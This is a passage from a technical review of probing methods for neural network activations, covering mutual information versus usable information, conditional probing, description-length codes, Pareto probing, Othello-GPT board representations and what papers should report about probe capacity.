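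Finite precision is another possible exception, which Pimentel and colleagues explicitly ignore. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that the final activations of some different prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. Their proof compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more, and assumes that information about position fades with distance. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the activations for the two sequences eventually round to the same numbers. In a related test, they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a long row of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the row reached a length of about 300. Such rounding is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, which assumes exact arithmetic.

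Such collisions seem rare in ordinary text. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit formats, but they compressed the models' weights, which does not limit the activations to a few values. A few collisions would hardly change the mutual information between activations and grammar, so finite precision is a minor objection to the theorem for ordinary sentences.

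Limited data is a much greater problem when applying the theorem to real probes. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's activations without error, in 28 seconds on average. But it runs GPT-2 on candidate tokens until one produces a matching activation, and it needs the activation at every position. A probe learns only from labelled examples, without access to the network. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. That criterion fits a prober's situation better than one that requires only that an inverse exists.

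### How probes can differ when the information does not

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same equation:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + average KL divergence

They point out that the cross-entropy can be low because the mutual information is high or because the KL divergence is small. They take a small divergence to mean that the probe has learned the task.

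Pimentel and colleagues are right that a probe's learning cannot make up for missing information. The KL divergence cannot be negative, so a cross-entropy far below H(T) always requires high mutual information. But what the probe learned matters when comparing layers or networks. If two of them carry the same information, any difference between their cross-entropies comes entirely from the KL divergence, and so depends on how well the probe learned to use each one.

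Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If selectivity is defined by cross-entropy instead of accuracy, the error of each method is a difference between two KL divergences, and the two errors differ only by terms that Zhu and Rudzicz consider irrelevant. Their derivation assumes ideal randomisation, in which the control labels are independent of the activations and the control vectors are independent of the tags. The original methods are far from this ideal. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend on the word, so a probe can predict many of them from the activations. The fastText vectors used as controls reduce the uncertainty about English tags from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

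Their experiment doesn't support the equivalence either. They trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was weak: 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but that correlation was also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. The results suggest that choosing probes by selectivity would often give different ones from choosing by gain.

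### Whether probers wanted mutual information

The second step of the argument, that mutual information is the natural measure, is the easiest to reject. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reviews published probes of Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear probe predicted the state of each square with 74 per cent accuracy when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but 99 per cent when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The moves determine the board under either set of labels, so activations that identify the moves carry all the information about both. Mutual information therefore could not reveal the most useful finding, that the network represents the board relative to the player whose turn it is.

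*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, distinguishes the information in an activation from the information later layers can use. A later layer performs a fixed and fairly simple computation, so information that only an elaborate decoder could extract may be useless to the network. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers who prefer simple probes have had this in mind. Their theorem is best understood as a proof that these researchers need a measure other than mutual information.

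Garg uses the data processing inequality in a more practical way. Since no probe on the activations can beat the best predictor that sees the whole input, that predictor's score is a ceiling. The floor is the score of a predictor that sees only some simple features of the input, much like a control function. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom and reports how much of it the probe recovers:

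U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The correct weight for each study depends on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the network has to infer. When the data became less informative, a probe's R² for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop was not evidence of a worse representation, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the range between them before the change and 82 per cent after it. The network's own estimates did get worse, and their error went from within 3 per cent of an ideal estimator's to more than twice as large. The ideal estimator knows the hidden variation between studies, which may explain part of this increase, but the network may also have made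 poorer use of what its activations contained.

Garg also calculated floors for published probes on language models:

- **Places.** Short letter sequences in a place's name predict its coordinates with an R² of 0.61 worldwide, and Llama-2 probes recover 63 to 77 per cent of the remaining headroom. Within New York City, the floor is 0.33, and the published scores are 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the 70-billion one.
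- **Users.** Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status have accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that sees only word sequences from the conversation reaches 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes.
- **Truth.** Probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers reach 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier trained on the wording is at chance.

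Language models' true ceilings are unknown, so Garg sets them to 1, which can make U too low but not too high. The floors also depend on which features the researcher chooses. A probe that beats a floor based on letter sequences might still rely on word associations, as Barenholtz's results with static vectors suggest.

### Information for someone who has to learn

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, changed the measure itself. Ordinary mutual information assumes that the true probabilities are known, so more training data can never add information. They replace this all-knowing observer with an agent who starts with prior beliefs and updates them after seeing N labelled examples, d_N. If p_θ stands for the agent's beliefs, its uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the true distribution and those beliefs:

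H_θ(T | d_N) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p_θ(t | d_N)

The Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which the activation reduces this uncertainty:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

This quantity can grow with more data, and it can be negative. Suppose an agent believes that two coins tend to land on the same side, and gives a match a probability of two thirds. In fact the coins are fair and independent. Before seeing either coin, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second. After seeing the first, its cross-entropy is

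−½ log₂(2/3) − ½ log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.085 bits

The first coin has therefore given the agent −0.085 bits of information. Ordinary mutual information would be zero.

The data processing inequality does not hold for such an agent either. BERT adds no information to a sentence in the original sense, but it can put the information into a form that lets the agent learn faster. With unlimited data, the Bayesian measure converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent considers the true distribution possible, given some technical conditions. If the agent rules that distribution out, the measure converges to usable information, the reduction in uncertainty available to a particular family of predictors.

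Pimentel and Cotterell estimated this quantity for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with training sets ranging from a single example to the whole corpus. With little data, random word vectors gave the agent much less information than fastText, but in English the gap slowly narrowed as the data grew, as expected if both identify the word. Zhang and Bowman's tagging results fit the same pattern, since training the network helped most when the probe had little data. Among the English models Pimentel and Cotterell tested, information was easiest to extract from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

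With very few examples, the BERT-type models gave negative information about English dependency labels, while fastText gave positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that large activations let an agent with a weak prior overfit. In practice, their agent is an ordinary probe with an L2 penalty, which is equivalent to a normal prior on the weights, centred at zero. They use only the most probable weights, whereas a full Bayesian agent would average over all plausible ones. A stronger penalty might have reduced the overfitting and removed the negative values. The curves therefore depend on the probe and prior as well as the activations, at least until there is enough data for the prior to stop mattering.

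## Measuring ease of extraction: usable information, description length and complexity curves

If every layer's activations identify the text, every layer carries the same mutual information about a word's part of speech. To compare layers, researchers therefore need to measure how hard the information is to extract. They can fix the kind of probe and measure how much information it extracts, measure how much the probe has to learn, or plot accuracy against the probe's complexity.

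### A property that no linear probe can read yet

Suppose a network reads short phrases, and its activation has only two numbers. The first, a, is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". The second, n, is 1 if the phrase contains "not". Counting "not bad" as praise, the four possible phrases are:

| Phrase | a | n | Praise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | yes |
| bad | 0 | 0 | no |
| not good | 1 | 1 | no |
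| not bad | 0 | 1 | yes |

A phrase is praise if exactly one of the two numbers is 1, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The two numbers completely determine whether a phrase is praise, so if the phrases are equally common, the activation carries 1 bit of mutual information about praise.

A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂n + b, which should be positive for praise and negative otherwise. Flipping the sign for the two phrases that are not praise gives four margins, all of which must be positive for the probe to be right every time:

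(w₁ + b), (−b), −(w₁ + w₂ + b), (w₂ + b)

These margins add up to zero whatever the weights are, so they cannot all be positive, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four phrases right. Because the loss is convex in the margin and the average margin is zero, the average loss cannot fall below the loss at a margin of zero, which is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss.

Suppose the next layer computes z = max(0, a + n − 1), which is 1 only for "not good". The sum a + n − 2z is then 1 for praise and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe that is also given z can classify every phrase correctly. The layer computed z from a and n, so it added no information about the phrase.

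### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that registers this difference. They start with a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, and measure the uncertainty that remains for the best member of the family:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y)

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label Y after seeing the activation R, and "inf" means the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see no activation. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction:

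I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

In the example, the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the extra layer, while the information usable by linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can be set to zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of normally distributed noise, usable information equals R² times the variance of the property, up to a constant factor, so researchers who report R² are already reporting a form of usable information.

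The estimate of usable information is the entropy of the labels minus the probe's cross-entropy on held-out data, the same number used earlier as a lower bound on mutual information. With a linear probe, this number can be far below the mutual information, but it misstates what linear probes can use only to the extent that the trained probe falls short of the best linear probe. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors of limited size, the bound on the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

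They use encrypted messages to illustrate how computation creates usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted version carry the same mutual information about the topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted version. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies usable information to testing datasets, says there is no violation, because the transformation only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only verbal, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and no such theorem holds for usable information.

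*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single examples. Suppose a probe gives "noun" a probability of 50 per cent without the activation and 80 per cent with it. If the word is a noun, the activation has supplied log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. If the word is a verb, the activation has supplied log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits, and the probe's prediction was better without it. Averages can hide such cases, so the values for single examples help to find where a probe fails.

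### What activations add to a baseline

To find out what a network has learned beyond the words themselves, researchers usually subtract the score of a probe on static word vectors from the score of a probe on activations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common in a text, and 80 per cent of the words can only be one or the other. The remaining words are ambiguous, like "run", and each use is as likely to be a noun as a verb. If a layer's activations encode only whether each ambiguous word is a noun or a verb, and nothing about the other words, then word vectors provide 0.8 bits and activations provide 0.2 bits. The subtraction gives −0.6 bits, although the activations provide exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

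Their alternative is to give the second probe both inputs. If B is the baseline vector and R the activation, the two methods are:

ordinary comparison = score(R) − score(B)

conditional probing = score(B and R together) − score(B)

In the example, the two inputs together provide the full 1 bit, so conditional probing gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits. When performance is measured by cross-entropy, this difference estimates the conditional usable information, H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

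Hewitt and Liang had suspected that ELMo's first layer seemed better than its second at part of speech only because word identity was easier to read there. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by using ELMo's static word vectors as the baseline for linear probes. These are some of their results, in bits:

| Property | Ordinary, layer 1 | Ordinary, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
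|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on the word removed half of the gap between the layers for the 17 tags and three quarters of it for the detailed ones, which largely confirms the suspicion. For dependency labels, most of the gap remained. In theory, conditional probing can never give less than the ordinary comparison, because adding the word vectors to the activations cannot hurt the best probe. For sentiment it gave 0.17 instead of 0.18, which must come from imperfect training or sampling error, so a remaining gap of 0.01 bits between two layers means little.

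In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer successor to BERT, the ordinary comparison suggests that information about part of speech declines in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the lost information is mostly information the word vectors already provide, and that the information context adds lasts much longer.

Conditional probing with linear probes still misses information that must be combined nonlinearly with the baseline. If the baseline B encodes only whether a phrase contains "good" or "bad", and the representation R encodes only whether it contains "not", together they determine whether the phrase is praise, but a linear probe on both gains 0 bits over one on B alone.

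Recent studies of language models often use the simpler subtraction. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B sorted words into three levels by how strongly a speaker stresses them. It reached 66.7 per cent accuracy on the model's contextual activations and 62.9 per cent on its embedding layer, which processes each word without context. The 3.8-point difference is evidence that context helps, but it could understate how much if the later activations have lost some information about the word. The model itself reached only 62.0 per cent when prompted with 500 examples.

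*Character Information in Language Models* uses a more specific baseline, the activations of a word's own tokens in a sentence that doesn't ask about the word. It compares these with the activation at the point where the answer to a question about the word's last letter should begin. For Qwen3-0.6B, probe accuracy exceeded a floor set by simple features of the word by 0.257 at the answer position and 0.307 at the word's own tokens. For the much larger phi-4, the margins were 0.434 and 0.344. Asking the question may still have added information in the smaller model, because the answer position may hold information that the word's tokens lack while having lost some that they contain.

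The same paper found that a linear probe could barely read a word's length from the word's own tokens (0.003 above the floor) but could read it at the answer position after a question about length and three worked examples (0.383 above). That looks like the XOR case, in which a later step makes a property linearly readable. But the paper leaves open whether the models compute anything new or only combine and reformat what the word's tokens contain, and usable information would rise either way.

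Conditional gains also depend on the data. In Garg's experiment with transformers that combine the results of several studies, the gain in R² from adding activations to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data became less informative. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations therefore achieved about 95 per cent of the possible gain in both conditions, so the smaller gain was not evidence of a worse representation.

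### Description length: a sender and a receiver

Usable information assumes that the best probe in the family is available, however many examples it takes to find it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) also wanted to measure the effort of finding it. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible.

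If the receiver doesn't know how the labels relate to the activations, the sender needs log₂ K bits for each label, where K is the number of possible labels. If both have the same probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The total for all labels is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the dataset. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, and a large enough probe could store all the labels in its weights. The description length therefore has to account for the probe too, and there are two ways to do this.

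The first is the variational code, which transmits the weights explicitly. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. The sender then chooses a distribution β of weights that work well, and the total cost is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − (average over weights θ drawn from β) Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. For example, suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight has to be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, encoding it takes 3.3 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight that makes no difference can keep its prior distribution and takes no bits. Simple rules take few bits to encode because they need few precise weights.

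The second is the online code, also called the prequential code, which never transmits the weights. The sender divides the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, and sends the first block at log₂ K bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

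L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i from 1 to S − 1

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

A dataset of eight words is enough to see how this works. Suppose that each activation is a single number, which alternates between 1 and 0, and that the labels are "noun" and "verb". The probe estimates the probability of each label from the examples it has seen with the same activation:

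p(noun | h) = (nouns seen with h + 1) / (examples seen with h + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the probe from becoming certain after one example. In the real task, every word with activation 1 is a noun and every word with activation 0 is a verb. In the random version, the labels are noun, verb, verb, noun, noun, noun, verb, verb. The blocks end after the second, fourth and eighth labels:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost of real labels (bits) | Cost of random labels (bits) |
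|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | nothing | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 4 | first 2 labels | 2 × log₂(3/2) = 1.17 | 2 × log₂ 3 = 3.17 |
| 5 to 8 | first 4 labels | 4 × log₂(4/3) = 1.66 | 4 × log₂ 2 = 4.00 |
| Total | | 4.83 | 9.17 |

Encoding the eight labels without a probe would take 8 bits. With the probe, the real labels take 4.83 bits. The random labels take 9.17, because training on the first two led the probe to predict the next two wrongly.

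The online code also gives an estimate of the probe's own description length. After training on all eight real labels, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 5/6, so encoding the labels with it would take 2.10 bits. The online code uses another 2.73 bits because the probe isn't known in advance. Voita and Titov offered this as an interpretation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved a version of it for neural networks, in which the difference between the two code lengths, up to a correction term, is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights.

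### Codelengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, with the same control task. Their main probe was nonlinear, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The results below give the real task first and the control task second, with codelengths in thousands of bits (kbits). Layer 0 consists of ELMo's static word vectors.

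| Layer | Accuracy (per cent) | Online code (kbits) | Variational code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

In layer 1, the accuracies on the real labels and the random control labels differ by less than 6 points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. There are about 950,000 labels, so the online code uses 0.10 bits per real label and 0.54 per control label.

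In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative. Every occurrence of a word has the same vector there, which helps the probe memorise one label per word but doesn't help when a word's tag depends on its context. The random labels still take 302 kbits to transmit, compared with 173 kbits for the real ones, because the probe has to learn them word by word, while similar words tend to share a real tag.

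The same pattern appears in the size of the probe trained with the variational code. Training removes units that would add more to the description length than they save. In layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers together kept 90 units for the real task and 532 for the control.

Voita and Titov argue that measuring description length doesn't require searching for the right probe. They tested ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In eight of them, the probe was more accurate on layer 0 for the control task than for the real one, but the control task's code was longer in all ten. The online code for the real task on layer 1 varied only between 87 and 96 kbits, while the control code varied much more, from 477 to 790. None of the probes was linear, so the experiment doesn't show that a linear probe would rank the layers in the same way.

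They also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. On a larger tagging dataset, the online code was 462 kbits long using the word vectors, 294 using the first random layer and 192 using the first trained layer. Relative to the word vectors, the random layer saved 62 per cent as many bits as the trained layer. The paper claims that random networks gain at most half as much from context as trained ones. This holds for some of its comparisons, but not for this one when measured in bits.

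A shorter code can have the same confound as a higher accuracy. Layer 1 needs fewer bits than layer 2 for the real tags (96 against 115), but also for the random ones (515 against 717), which suggests that word identity is easier to learn from layer 1. The probe may be using word identity to predict the real tags. Hewitt and colleagues point out that conditional probing could be combined with description length, which would help to show whether the shorter code depends on word identity.

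As the dataset grows, the extra bits used while the probe is still learning are spread over more labels, and for a probe that learns well, the bits per label approach the V-entropy of its family. Description length is therefore most informative when labels are scarce. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code also depends on the learning algorithm. For a linear probe, this includes the L2 penalty. A probe with too weak a penalty can make confident mistakes on the early blocks, and a label to which it gives a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits to encode. The penalty for each block must also be chosen using only labels already sent, because the receiver must be able to train the same probe.

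Researchers still use description-length probing. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to phonological features in several languages and divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength to compare datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the method to measure gender information because ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe in evaluating explanations of how models use context.

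*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), on the time-series model Chronos, keeps updating one probe with a mixture of new and old examples instead of retraining it for every block. This saves memory but makes the code longer if the probe forgets what it learned earlier. According to the paper, a good probe should also fail to compress a control task. This is true when labels are shuffled across examples, as in the dataset of eight words, but not for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where a word has the same label each time it appears. The probe on ELMo's first layer compressed those labels about tenfold, from more than 5,000 kbits to 515.

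### Accuracy against complexity

The variational code depends on the prior, which the researcher chooses. If sender and receiver agree on a prior concentrated around weights that solve the task, describing the probe adds almost nothing to the code length. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Pareto Probing*. They also reject always choosing the most accurate probe, which Pimentel had defended with other co-authors. They propose training many probes and plotting the accuracy of each against its complexity.

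A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how well a representation does at all levels of complexity. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and there are probes with complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75. The third is worse than the second in both respects and drops out. The area is

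(0.5 − 0.2) × 0.60 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.80 = 0.58

They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, which adds up how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. For other probes, they shuffled the labels across tokens and measured how many the probe could memorise, using its accuracy on the training data rather than on held-out text.

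Pimentel and his co-authors found that when they used only simple linear probes, the best representation for part of speech was a separate vector for each word, with no context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, these vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. The researchers call it nonsensical to conclude that such vectors encode more grammar than BERT. They blame the task, since a table of each word's usual tag already scores 86 per cent in English.

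The complexity measure may be partly responsible. The word vectors were trained together with the probe, but the penalty in the paper's formula covers only the probe's weights. Training could therefore make the vectors longer and the weights smaller, which would make the probe look simpler without changing its predictions. This could not happen with BERT's activations, because they were fixed.

The harder task they recommend is dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the grammatical head of every word in a sentence. Using memorisation as the measure of complexity, they obtained these hypervolumes:

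| Language | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Basque | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.27 | 0.25 |

BERT has a clear advantage in three languages and a small one in Turkish, while fastText is slightly ahead in Marathi. This supports their view that easy tasks had hidden much of what BERT contributes. The results still depend on the researcher's choices, because the complexity measure affects the ranking and the range of complexity covered affects the hypervolume.

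### Ease depends on the labels: Othello-GPT

A probe's accuracy depends as much on the choice of labels as on the probe itself. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello, which is played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent, while probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7 per cent. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

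Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Probe and labels | First set of activations | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
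| One hidden layer: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The reason is the XOR problem again. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe can read whose disc it is but cannot combine this with whose turn it is, so it cannot recover the colour. Since 53 per cent of the squares in Li's data were empty, a probe that identified every empty square and chose the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the observed 75 per cent. The other probe could compute the XOR itself because it had a hidden layer.

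The linear probe therefore failed because of how the board was labelled. On positions where black is always to move, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those positions should succeed with the original labels. A researcher who gets a poor linear score should consider whether the property combines two simpler ones before concluding that the network doesn't represent it. The network's own layers are also nonlinear, and one more unit was enough to solve the example with "good" and "not", so the next layer may still find it easy to use a property that a linear probe can't read.

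Accuracy can also rise between layers because attention brings in information from other tokens. Nanda and his colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9 per cent after it. Before that step, a token's activation contains no information about earlier moves. Attention adds it, so the mutual information between the activation and the board increases along with the usable information.

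The model also uses the directions found with the new labels. When Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the activations to change a disc's owner, the model's predicted moves mostly became legal for the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with Li and colleagues' more elaborate editing method.

But ease of extraction did not guarantee this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, and linear probes read the board about equally well from the first layer of models with one, four and eight layers. Similar edits changed the moves of the four-layer model but not those of the one-layer model, which still played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. The edits may have had no effect there because the one-layer model has no later layer to work out legal moves from the board.

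## What to report about a probe's capacity

Two probes can reach the same held-out accuracy even if one could have learned almost any labels and the other could not. Readers can tell them apart only if the researchers report how they trained each probe and what other labels it could fit. Most of these numbers take little computation once the activations are saved.

### What every paper needs, and what comparisons need

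A paper that claims a property is decodable should report at least the following:

| What to report | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The kind of probe, and its rank if limited | The property is linearly readable, when a hidden layer in the probe computed it |
| The size of the activations and the number of training examples | A perfect fit to the training labels is evidence, when the probe could have fitted any labels |
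| The penalty, its formula and how the researchers chose it | Two probes with "α = 1" are equally restrained |
| Training and held-out scores | A low held-out score means the information is missing, when the probe overfitted |
| A control score under the same penalty | The network represents the property, when the probe may have memorised words |
| The score on a baseline representation | The network worked out the property, when the input reveals it directly |
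| The spread over splits or seeds | A small difference is real |

The baseline can considerably change how a probe's result is interpreted. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses linear probes to predict how much text a model has yet to write. In one setting, a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over always predicting the median. *Inside the Loop* (2026) applied its probes to an untrained copy of its model and found every accuracy within 0.008 of chance, so the signal in the trained model came from training.

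The spread matters most when test sets are small. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on one Gemma model scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 with three different seeds. All the paper's scores for individual seeds are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test set had 48 examples and that the best and worst seeds differ by only seven correct answers. The spread of control scores should be reported too. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* found that its two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages.

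Barez and colleagues give six standards for probing studies, including control tasks and stability across seeds and data splits. They do not mention the regularisation penalty or the number of training examples, although both affect how much a probe can memorise.

Papers that rank layers or models should also report the effective degrees of freedom at each layer, because the same penalty can restrict a probe more at one layer than at another. They should also include a learning curve or a codelength, because a ranking can depend on the amount of training data.

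Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this dependence with 32 to a million labels per probe. Their error is 1 minus the AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. For one type of probe that judges whether statements are true, they fitted a formula to seven Qwen2.5 models. It puts the gap in error between the smallest and largest model at about 0.26 with 1,000 labels and 0.12 with a million. The formula is approximate, but a comparison at 1,000 labels would clearly make the small model's disadvantage look much larger than it is with a million.

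Which probe is better can also depend on the number of labels. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Wu and Wei's simpler probe has 3,584 weights and reads one token at one layer, while their larger one has 100,352 weights and reads every token at every layer. The simpler probe needs fewer labels to get close to its best score, but the larger one overtakes it when labels are plentiful.

Two probes with the same number of weights can still differ in capacity. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) padded the smaller of two inputs with zeros to give both probes the same number of weights, but warns that this does not make the two fits comparable. An L2-penalised probe gives the added zeros no weight, so the padding leaves its capacity unchanged.

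### A complete report with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two linear probes use layer 12 of an imaginary language model to predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. The two classes are equally common, and no document has words in both the training and test sets.

| Item | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of probe | Linear, rank 1 | Linear, rank 1 |
| Numbers per activation | 4,096 | 4,096 |
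| Training / test words | 6,000 / 2,000 | 6,000 / 2,000 |
| α, where the loss is average cross-entropy + α‖w‖² | 0.083 | 0.000083 |
| The same penalty as scikit-learn's C | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| How chosen | Best validation cross-entropy of seven values from 0.0001 to 100 | Software default |
| Effective degrees of freedom (approximate) | 430 | 3,900 |
| Training accuracy | 93.5% | 100% |
| **Held-out accuracy** | **91.0%** | **91.0%** |
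| Held-out cross-entropy | 0.33 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Control task, one random label per word type, same penalty | 61% | 79% |
| Static word vectors, penalty chosen in the same way | 83% | 88% |
| Held-out accuracy with 600 training words | 88% | 78% |
| Standard deviation over five splits | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Average cosine between the weights from different splits | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With 6,000 training words and 4,096 dimensions, a probe without a penalty could fit almost any labelling, so B's perfect training score is uninformative. B also learned random word labels much better than A did. Its selectivity is 12 points, compared with A's 30, and its lead over static word vectors is 3 points, compared with A's 8.

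This shows that B had much more opportunity than A to reach its score by memorising words, though it doesn't prove that B's 91 per cent came from doing so. A's score is therefore better evidence about the network. B also needs more training data, and its cross-entropy shows that it makes more confident mistakes. The direction of its weights varies considerably between splits, so they would be a poor choice for editing the model. A paper that reported only the accuracy and its spread would make the two probes look interchangeable.

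### What recent papers report

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to separate English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They chose the layer and the penalty on the same validation set. This did not inflate their main results, because they tested the probes on separate benchmarks of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On CoLA, one of these benchmarks, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 (95 per cent confidence interval), compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the sentence's probability under the model.

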